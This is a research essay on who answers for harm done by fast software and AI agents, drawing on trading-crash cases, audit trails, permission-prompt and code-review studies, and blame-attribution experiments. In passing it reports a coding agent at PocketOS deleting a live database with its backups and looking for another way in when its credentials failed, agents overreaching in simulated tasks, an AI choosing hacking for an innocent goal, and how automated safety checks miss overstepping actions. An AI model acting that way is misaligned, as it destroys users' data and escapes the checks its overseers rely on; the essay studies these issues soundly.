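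Knight and Citigroup each held most of the records that investigators needed. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was much harder to explain because so many firms had taken part. US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered. *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT* (Schiffrin, 2025), written for the advocacy group Better Markets, reports that nearly $1 trillion of value temporarily disappeared and that some shares traded at $1 and others at over $100,000.

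Regulators published preliminary findings within two weeks of the crash but did not release their full findings until 30 September, according to the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). One CFTC commissioner wrote that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*). Investors were already nervous about Europe's economy and buyers were becoming scarce when one firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion. Other traders carried the shock into other markets within minutes. This is Bovens's problem of many hands spread across a whole market, because each firm could explain its own trades but those explanations did not explain the crash.

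The best-known person to be punished was Navinder Sarao, a British trader arrested in April 2015, almost five years after the flash crash. He had placed bogus orders, and prosecutors initially charged him with 22 offences that carried up to 380 years in prison. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). The newspaper says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. He was guilty of market abuse, but calling him the man who caused the crash gives him more blame than the evidence supports.

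Part of the difficulty was that the US had no single record of orders across all its exchanges. According to the Federal Register (2012), the one system that let regulators identify brokers' customers covered only completed trades, not orders that traders had changed or cancelled. Investigators need records of cancelled orders in cases about bogus ones. The SEC therefore adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies to plan a Consolidated Audit Trail that would follow every order from its creation to its completion or cancellation, and show whose order it was.

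The SEC has since cut the system back. Firms no longer report information that personally identifies customers, and the SEC's chairman wants to rescind Rule 613 and have firms report directly to the SEC, mainly because of problems with cost, governance and funding (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). He expects the change to take until late 2027. Another amendment allows data more than three years old to be deleted, according to A-Team Insight's *SEC Approves Cost-Saving Measures for the Consolidated Audit Trail*. If that had applied after the flash crash, the records could have been gone by the time Sarao was arrested, unless investigators had already copied them.

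The chairman's complaints about cost are reasonable, since firms pay for an audit trail every year and may need it only after a rare event. But spending less on the trail makes it harder to explain a crash or identify who contributed to it. A company deciding how long to keep its agents' logs faces the same choice on a smaller scale.

### Testing, kill switches and named owners

European rules cover in more detail how firms build and run trading algorithms. The EU's current standards took effect in 2018, when the UK was a member, and they still applied to UK firms in 2025. Firms must test an algorithm in simulation, including under stressed conditions, and check that it works with the exchange's systems. They must then release it in a controlled way, and limit and monitor what it does. They also need a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

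The EU standards also require the records of an order to identify which person or algorithm decided to trade and which carried out the trade. The firm must be able to link each order to the trader, desk or client responsible. This is probably the closest existing model for proposals to give AI agents identifiers and enter them in registries. An identifier shows only which program acted, so accountability also depends heavily on whether the firm keeps good records of who owns that program and who may run it.

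The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. The FCA read the firms' assessments of their own compliance, requested data and met some of them. Most firms understood the rules better than those in a 2018 review, and most kept complete inventories of their algorithms. The better inventories described what each algorithm was supposed to do, who owned it, who could operate it and which limits applied. Some firms required a senior manager approved by the regulator to authorise every change, however small.

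All ten firms had adequate preset limits. The weaknesses were more often in how people were organized. In some cases nobody had clearly defined or written down who owned the limits. Some inventories did not list who was allowed to operate an algorithm. Some compliance staff understood the controls poorly and so could do little to challenge the traders. At some firms, a few people had to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse.

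Firms that bought algorithms from other companies relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendor had developed the algorithm. Most companies that deploy AI agents are in this position, because they did not train the model and cannot inspect it in any depth. A trading firm can at least ask the vendor what rules the algorithm follows, but the developer of an AI agent often could not give a complete answer to that question.

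The FCA's review is encouraging about preset limits, but it is limited evidence about whether they reduce harm. It covered only ten firms and relied heavily on their own documents. It checked whether the firms had the controls that the rules require, but did not compare how often their algorithms had gone wrong. The early follow-up was also light. A month after the review, the FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had asked two firms for attestations (formal assurances that they would meet the requirements) and had made no further requests for data.

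American examiners have found more basic failures. The *Market Access Rule* page from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that had no preset limits on their orders to some trading venues. The findings are from 2022, more than ten years after Rule 15c3-5 took effect. Citigroup's missing limit was a similar lapse at one of the world's largest banks, whose regulator had been complaining for years.

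The limits seem to work well when firms have them and set them sensibly, though firms do not reliably do either. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of sales without anyone having to pay attention. Knight's emails, Citigroup's warnings and both firms' monitoring teams all depended on someone noticing in time, and nobody did. These cases went badly enough to reach a regulator, so they exclude the occasions when a person read a warning and cancelled an order. They still give little reason to rely on live human review as the main protection against fast software.

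### How much of this applies to AI agents

Brokers have to register with a regulator, which can examine and fine them. Unlike brokers and Waymo, most companies that deploy AI agents have no such regulator.

Trading programs also do only a few kinds of things: buy, sell, change orders and cancel them. Each order has a price and a quantity, so it is fairly easy to define when an order is too big or its price is too far from the market. An agent with access to a company's email and files can do many more kinds of things, and most of them can't be checked against a numerical limit. For example, such a limit can't catch a wrong bank account number, because it looks the same as a right one.

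Exchanges also help, because orders have to pass through them or similar venues, which can reject orders that break their rules. AI agents' actions don't all pass through one place, but some important ones pass through companies that can block them. A bank can refuse a payment over a certain amount or delay the first payment to a new account. A cloud host can refuse to delete a live database and its backups together, whoever asks. Such a rule would have helped PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted both.

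Losses in trading also show up quickly. Knight's staff could see within minutes that they had a problem, and the firm could later calculate how much it had lost. But the supplier would find out about the wrong account only when the money failed to arrive, and the students whom the research leader's agent turned away might never learn that they had been treated unfairly. A limit on losses is of little use if nobody can measure the losses until long afterwards.

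The biggest difference between SMARS and an AI agent is that the agent has discretion. SMARS sent millions of orders because it followed old instructions that Knight had forgotten. The failure was surprising, but a better test would have revealed it, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias and Sparrow describe. An AI agent makes choices that nobody wrote into its code, and testing may not reveal all of them. The Knight case is therefore good evidence that a firm can remain accountable for software that acts too fast to watch, but much weaker evidence about software that acts unpredictably.

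Preset limits avoid some of this difficulty because they work without anyone needing to know why the software did what it did. A cap on payments stops a large transfer whether the agent has misread an invoice, followed a fraudster's instructions or made a choice that nobody can explain. But an ordinary trading program does not look for another way in when an exchange rejects its order, whereas an AI agent may, as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials failed.

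A limit on an agent therefore has to be enforced where the agent cannot change it or get round it. Many firms in the FCA review applied their checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Companies could do the same with agents by enforcing limits in the systems that make payments or change records. An instruction to the agent not to exceed $10,000 is closer to one of Citigroup's soft blocks, because it works only if the agent follows it.

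Limits on totals are also worth copying. Subagents' actions, like SMARS's child orders, may each look harmless. A company could cap its agents' total spending per hour, or the number of supplier accounts they may change per night. A cap on the number of changes would probably not have helped in the supplier case, though, because a single wrong account number caused the damage. The retailer needed a rule specifically for bank details, such as delaying any change until the supplier confirmed it by phone.

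Somebody has to think of each of these rules in advance. That is fairly easy for payments, deletions and other actions that companies already know are dangerous. It is harder for priorities that nobody has thought to write down, such as the research leader's commitment to her students.

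## Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

Preset limits can't cover everything an agent might do, so companies often rely on a person to catch mistakes the limits miss. Coding agents have usually used permission prompts for this. The agent shows the user a command it wants to run, such as one that deletes a folder, and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. These prompts give users real influence over the agent only if they read them. If a user clicks through without reading, the record will still show that a human approved every step.

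### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how often people refuse a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

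Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also tested "auto mode" on the same commands. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks the ones it classes as too risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode let through, and 110 got past both. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

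People also refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on, which is consistent with approval fatigue. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The study's biggest weakness is probably that the testers were not working on their own projects. Someone who could lose their own database has more reason to read a command than someone in a test environment, who may assume nothing there can do harm. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, or whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous one appeared. If the timing was not random, testers who had long sessions may have differed from the others in ways besides tiredness.

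Anthropic published the results to explain why auto mode would become the standard setting for most of its customers, so it was also defending a product decision. A month earlier, two of its employees had told the developer and blogger Simon Willison in an interview that almost everyone at the company already used auto mode.

The company also looked at sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and flagged sessions are not typical. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment.

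A careful engineer working on a live system would surely catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even if real users caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still miss about 59%.

### Why people miss things

Psychologists documented this problem long before anyone used AI agents. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, it led people to miss problems that an automated system had not flagged and to follow the system's advice when it was wrong, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers call these errors of omission and errors of commission, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to limited attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else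 to think about, according to a summary of that review in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Programmers have a lot else to think about when a prompt interrupts them in the middle of a project.

People don't always accept a machine's advice, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. But the participants' task was to weigh the advice. A permission prompt interrupts what its reader is trying to do, and the quickest way to dismiss it is to approve.

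*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did much better than Anthropic's testers. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

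Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Yan's study used only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Some approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. Among participants asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted the call. The study suggests that people do better with a few readable prompts than with a long series of technical ones, but it doesn't show that most people catch dangerous actions.

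An agent's finished work can be just as hard to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but still passed the basic automatic tests. The instructions warned that passing these tests did not prove the code correct, and participants could read the code, question the agent and run their own tests. They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the work was sound at four or five out of five.

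A supervisor's sincere assurance that she checked the work is weak evidence that she checked it well. Time spent was a better indicator. People who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for those who did not. Skill also seemed to help. Programmers who described themselves as advanced fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only a handful of each. Extensive experience with AI agents made no difference.

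In other tasks the defect made the automatic tests fail, and participants readily noticed it. This made them more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, people supervising good agents would be likely to miss silent defects, because they rarely see a failure that reminds them to look. The same would apply to the retailer's employee, because a wrong bank account number in the right format is a silent defect.

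### What users do in practice

Anthropic's customers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that people miss mistakes, because nearly all the commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The number of people who avoid the prompts is more telling. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

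*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative; for example, it showed a script's name but not what the script would do.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about agents' permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Because these are self-reports, the true figures may well be worse.

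But the same people supervise in other ways. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, and 52% said they check the result afterwards. Anthropic's customers also object much more often when Claude Code shows them a plan, rejecting 39% of plans.

As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to shift from approving its actions to monitoring it and interrupting. In usage data Anthropic published in February 2026, newer users let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had used it about 750 times. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) to around 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but The Decoder reported that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

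The reasons for interrupting also count against Anthropic's reading. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic does not list stopping something dangerous among the common reasons. The interruptions show that experienced users still pay some attention, which the approvals do not show, but they are not evidence that these users would notice a dangerous command.

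### Whether anyone reads the code

Open-source projects keep a public record of human review. A programmer or an agent proposes a change to shared code in a "pull request", and someone then decides whether to merge it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. Of those with a recorded review, 58.8% were reviewed only by other AI tools.

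In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's, calculated from counts given by Duma and colleagues. Much of the apparent neglect of agents' work therefore reflects how these projects treat everyone's code. The content of the reviews did differ. About a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's work.

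It is unclear whether human review of agents' code is becoming more or less common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for code written by people. But Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) put the share at 44.3% among 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026.

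Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a reviewer. Amplifying does not count the author of the pull request as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined the agent's work was the developer who had assigned it. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' code gets more independent review than people's; otherwise it gets less. For accountability, it seems better not to count her, because although she can answer for the work, nobody else has checked whether she reviewed it properly.

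Reviewers may also be growing more lenient. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. They approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Over roughly the same months, approval of human programmers' code in the same projects went down. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the year. If the code was improving, it was sensible to approve more of it with fewer comments. However, a study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with people's code.

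### How much one person can stop

Even an attentive supervisor doesn't have time to review everything a fast agent does. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and she needs 30 seconds to review each one, she can review 120 an hour, or 20%. If dangerous actions are spread evenly among the 600 and she catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones she reviews, she stops about 2.7% of all dangerous actions (20% × 13.6%). After 50 reviews, or 25 minutes, her catch rate might drop to 5%, and she would then stop 1%.

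The reviewer's low catch rate matters more here than her lack of time. If the agent has to wait for her, she can read everything, but the agent slows to a fifth of its speed. If the company hired four more reviewers, the five together would stop only 13.6% of dangerous actions. Reviewers could also read faster, since Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt, but that wouldn't raise the share they stop above 13.6% either.

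The sum changes a good deal if people review something other than single actions:

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that a person sees | Caught when seen | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads as many actions as she can | 20% | 13.6% | 2.7% |
| Five people read every action | 100% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| One person reads every plan | 50% (assumed) | 40% (assumed) | 20% |
| An automated check flags actions and a person decides, at the testers' catch rate | 89% | 13.6% | 12% |
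| The same, at the catch rate for flagged actions in Yan's study | 89% | 53.9% | 48% |
| An automated check blocks what it flags | 0% | n/a | 89% |

The row for plans is the most speculative. If the agent proposes a plan every 60 actions, it produces ten an hour, and a person with half an hour to review them can spend three minutes on each. But nobody has measured how many dangerous actions a reader could foresee from a plan. Users reject 39% of plans, but this is not a catch rate, because they also reject plans that are merely not what they wanted. Reviewing plans also would not catch actions that an agent improvises, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

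Flagging cuts the number of actions a supervisor has to review to a manageable level. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or between two and three an hour at this pace. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the supervisor would see about three flags an hour, and roughly one in six would be for a dangerous action. She is far more likely to stay attentive at that rate than if she reviewed every action and only one in a thousand was dangerous. Cursor, which supplied the agent at PocketOS, says that its own check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The agent often finds a safer way to proceed by itself, so only about 7% of chats are interrupted at all.

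But flagging an action does not ensure that the person decides well. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model screened the 18 actions first and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. People blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than when they reviewed everything. The figure in the table's last row is so much higher because nobody can approve a flagged action there. However, the 89% comes from Anthropic's test of its own product, and the earlier version did somewhat worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped.

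Companies can also reduce how many actions need approval by running an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can work without affecting anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely in a sandbox cut the number of approval prompts by 84%. That would reduce 600 prompts to 96, which one person can read in 48 minutes.

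A narrower option is to ask a person only about actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took through customers' software were irreversible. The estimate comes from a model that saw single actions without their full context, and the proportion would be higher for an agent that spends its day sending emails. Still, at 0.8%, an agent that takes 600 actions an hour would need about five decisions an hour from a person, who could spend several minutes on each and judge them well, which wouldn't be possible for all 600.

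Asking people to review more actions could even make oversight worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. Fewer dangerous actions got through when the system referred 64% to 72% of actions to the reviewer than when it referred them all. Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires rather than measuring it in real people, so the exact percentages mean little. But a company that adds review requests to look careful could plausibly end up with less protection.

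### Empty ritual or better supervision

This evidence fits two explanations. One is that human approval has become a formality: people click because the software requires it, and the click mainly records them as responsible for the result. The other is that people have sensibly stopped reading every command and now focus on reviewing plans, interrupting the agent and checking finished work.

For single actions in a long session, the first account seems right. A reviewer who catches only 5% of clearly dangerous commands is not a safeguard, and a company that cites the reviewer's approvals as proof of oversight is misleading itself or others. The problem is not unique to AI, since Knight Capital's staff also ignored warnings that arrived among routine messages.

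The second account is right about where people put their effort, but there is much less evidence that this effort catches serious mistakes. Users reject plans and interrupt agents mostly to get better work from them. In the best direct measurement of people checking finished work, Dissanayake's programmers fixed 39% of silent defects in short tasks with clear requirements, so their checking helped but was not reliable.

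Checking afterwards is fine for mistakes that someone can reverse, which include most coding mistakes. It could also have worked for the retailer, because the wrong bank account number did no harm until the next payment run. Comparing the night's changes to bank details with the suppliers' own invoices before that run could have saved the $30,000. A review the next morning would have been too late for PocketOS, which lost its backups along with its database.

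The people who change how they supervise agents are mostly those who have the power to do so. An experienced programmer can read her agent's plans, put it in a sandbox and decide when it should stop, while an employee whose IT department has fixed the settings can only approve what appears on the screen. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

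### When software gives the approval

Claude Code now starts in auto mode unless someone changes the setting. In this mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a second model "reviews actions instead of you". So if an agent deletes the wrong files, the user has not approved the deletion and may never have seen it.

The check can't be held accountable, for the same reasons that an agent can't, so the company that built it should take on much of the responsibility that used to fall on the user. Anthropic designed the check, made it the standard setting, knows roughly how often it fails, and can improve it for everyone at once. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, Anthropic used the results to strengthen it, which no user could have done. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. But a flaw in the check is also more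 serious than one person's carelessness, because it exposes all users at the same time, whereas careless people make different mistakes.

The deployer still has a share of the responsibility. Administrators can turn auto mode off or add rules that always block certain actions. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says the check does not replace careful human review there. A retailer that ignored this advice and relied on the check to protect its suppliers' bank details would find that hard to justify. But a company can also use such advice to shift blame back to its users, as Tesla tried to do with its warnings to drivers. It is much fairer to have the product stop and ask about those few changes than to rely on users remembering a paragraph in an announcement.

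Users remain answerable for what they ask for, though vague instructions complicate this. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. A request to "clean up" a pull request, for example, does not obviously permit an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The fault seems to lie more with the check than with the user, because people use agents so that they don't have to spell out every step.

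The arrangement also has a handover problem. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. She then has to judge what are likely to be the hardest cases, when she may not have looked at the agent's work for an hour. If she approves the next command and it does damage, the record will show that she approved it. Anyone deciding whether to hold her responsible would need to know what the prompt showed her, how long she had to consider it, and what the agent had done while she was away.

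## Whom people blame when a human and an AI act together

Most people who hear that an AI agent has done harm blame someone without ever learning what its supervisor saw or how long she had to decide. Elish concluded from press coverage that the blame tends to fall on the nearest human. Accidents differ too much for press coverage to show whether that person got more than a fair share of the blame. Psychologists can get closer to an answer by telling different people the same story and changing only whether one of the parties is a person or a machine.

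### Two drivers, one of them a machine

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge made-up crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver steered, and the second driver watched and could take over. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In one kind of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

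When only one driver made a mistake, people put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. In the first study, with 786 people, a machine that was driving badly got a blame score of 68 if another machine was supposed to be watching it, but 57 if a human was.

This result does not support Elish, because the human did not absorb the blame that the machine lost. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, also gives the scores for the humans. A human who failed to intervene scored 73 when the main driver was a machine and 74 when it was another human.

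The effect also shrank as the studies became more realistic. In the first two, humans got about 17 points more blame than machines when both had erred. When the researchers presented the crashes as newspaper articles, the gap was 11 points, and when they showed such articles to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was under 3. Awad and colleagues point out that the human still got more blame in 82% of the demographic groups they examined. But a gap that small would probably make little difference to how a jury divided fault.

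Participants even gave a score of 33 to someone who was only a passenger in a fully automated car that failed to swerve. However, they gave 36 to an ordinary car or its manufacturer when the human driver failed to swerve, so they may have been reluctant to score anyone or anything near zero. The experiments by Beckers and colleagues come closer to Elish's concern because the drivers in them could not reasonably have avoided the crash, whereas the humans who failed to swerve in the earlier studies had made a real mistake.

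### A colleague or an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, gave participants a story about a bank employee who processes loan applications with a partner, either a colleague or an AI system. An internal audit finds that the team did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. The story leaves unclear which of the two was at fault, as is often the case in real offices. Participants moved a slider to divide responsibility between the employee and the partner.

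Across four experiments with 1,801 people in total, the employee got 7 to 14 more points out of 100 when the partner was an AI rather than a colleague. For a filing error that only caused another team some overtime, for example, the employee scored 65 alongside an AI and 54 alongside a colleague. The effect was about as large when participants imagined being the employee, although people usually try to excuse themselves.

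Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose what it does. In the experiment that tested this, participants' ratings of each partner's autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. Whether the AI seemed to have a mind did not explain it.

The slider may explain some of the rest. It had only two ends, so any responsibility participants did not give to the AI went to the employee. Someone who thought a machine can't be responsible for anything, and that the bank's managers were at fault for installing it, had no way to say so. Opinions were also far more divided about the AI teams. In one experiment, the scores for these teams were about twice as spread out as those for the human teams, which suggests that some participants gave the employee nearly all the responsibility and others did not. All four experiments concerned bank loans, and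 the researchers did not register their plans in advance.

Even so, the loan officer is in a similar position to the retailer's employee the morning after her agent changed the bank details. Her manager knows that she and the agent produced a bad result together, but not how. These experiments suggest that the manager would hold her more responsible than if she had shared the job with a colleague.

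### Who chose the harmful act

The result can reverse when people know what the AI did. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which someone hacks into bank accounts and customers lose money. The experiments varied who set the goal and who chose hacking to reach it. Participants scored each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other.

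| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI sets its own goal and chooses hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells a human to hack accounts, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks a human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

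People mostly blame the user when the user orders the crime (misuse), and mostly blame the AI when it picks a criminal method for an innocent goal (misalignment). Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference.

The table also shows that people can blame an AI more than its user and still judge it more leniently than they would judge a human for the same conduct. Deciding to hack accounts scores 94 for a human and 74 for an AI, and innocently asking for money scores 50 for a human and 26 for an AI.

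That explains much of the apparent conflict between these studies. Carro and Lagnado list earlier experiments that found more blame for the machine, less blame for it, or no difference. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a 2026 study of mock jurors, notes that whether the AI gets more or less blame depends on the comparison. Experiments that compare an AI with a human in the same role tend to find less blame for the AI. They tend to find more when the AI chose the harmful act and is compared with a user who did not. If nobody knows who chose the act, as with the loan teams, the human gets more of the blame.

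The experiments differ in other ways, including the harm, the rating scale and whether anyone committed a crime, so framing may not be the whole explanation. Having people rate the same story with a slider and with separate scores would show how much the scale matters.

In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado also added a developer who had either ignored security test results or never run any tests. People judged the developer about equally in both cases, so they did not treat ignorance of the danger as an excuse. Adding the developer lowered the user's scores but hardly changed the AI's. The user's scores fell most when the user had made only an innocent request.

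In another experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. When the user had ordered the hacking, splitting the AI made no such difference.

The way a company writes an incident report can affect whom readers blame. If the report names an employee and "the AI" but leaves out the developer and whoever set the permissions, readers will probably blame the employee more. If it describes a long chain of subagents, the person who launched them could seem less responsible than she was.

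### How responsible the overseer feels

Supervisors also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, they saw six possible responses and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI had greyed out the responses it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

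People with only one option said afterwards that they felt less morally responsible than the others did. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change, so the people with one option did not shift responsibility to the company that built the system.

A single option with a reject button is much like a permission prompt. Participants given this design rejected the option only about 3% of the time. They also made better decisions than everyone else, because the AI always left a correct answer available in the first nine rounds. Cutting six options to two did not noticeably improve decisions. The single-option design made the drone safer, but it also made its overseers feel least responsible.

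In the last round, the drone crashed whatever people chose, so that everyone would experience a failure. People who had several options still felt more responsible. Some of them had also crashed the drone earlier by choosing badly, which may have affected their answers. But the result raises the possibility that a company could make supervisors feel responsible just by giving them more options. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices", which they say should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

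In the loan experiments, by contrast, people who imagined working with an AI took more responsibility. This may be because the loan officer in the story was free to exercise judgment, while an overseer with one option had almost no freedom. Someone who approves agents' actions all day may therefore feel that the decisions are not really hers, while outsiders who know only that a human approved them may hold her responsible. Nobody has tested this directly, since the drone study did not ask outsiders.

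### Principals who hide behind agents

People may take the blame for agents they could not control, but they can also use an agent to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* with a game in which participants privately saw ten die rolls and reported each number. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so a participant who saw a two and reported a six earned four extra cents.

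In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who delegated, honesty depended on how they gave their instructions:

- About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows two, report six".
- About 50% were honest when they chose examples for the machine to learn from, some of which contained false reports.
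- About 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues argue that people are reluctant to cheat because they don't like to see themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction reduces this reluctance. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. This explanation is plausible, but when the researchers asked participants about their moral feelings, they found no clear pattern in the answers.

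Most people today instruct agents in plain language, not with the dial. When 390 participants wrote instructions this way, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a later experiment about declaring income for tax, people who instructed a machine meant it to declare 83% of their income, compared with 85% for those who instructed a human. So using a machine makes little difference by itself. Cheating seems to depend on whether the principal can ask for a result without specifying how to get it. A manager who tells an agent to "get our supplier costs down by Friday" is using plain language, but the request resembles the dial because it doesn't specify a method.

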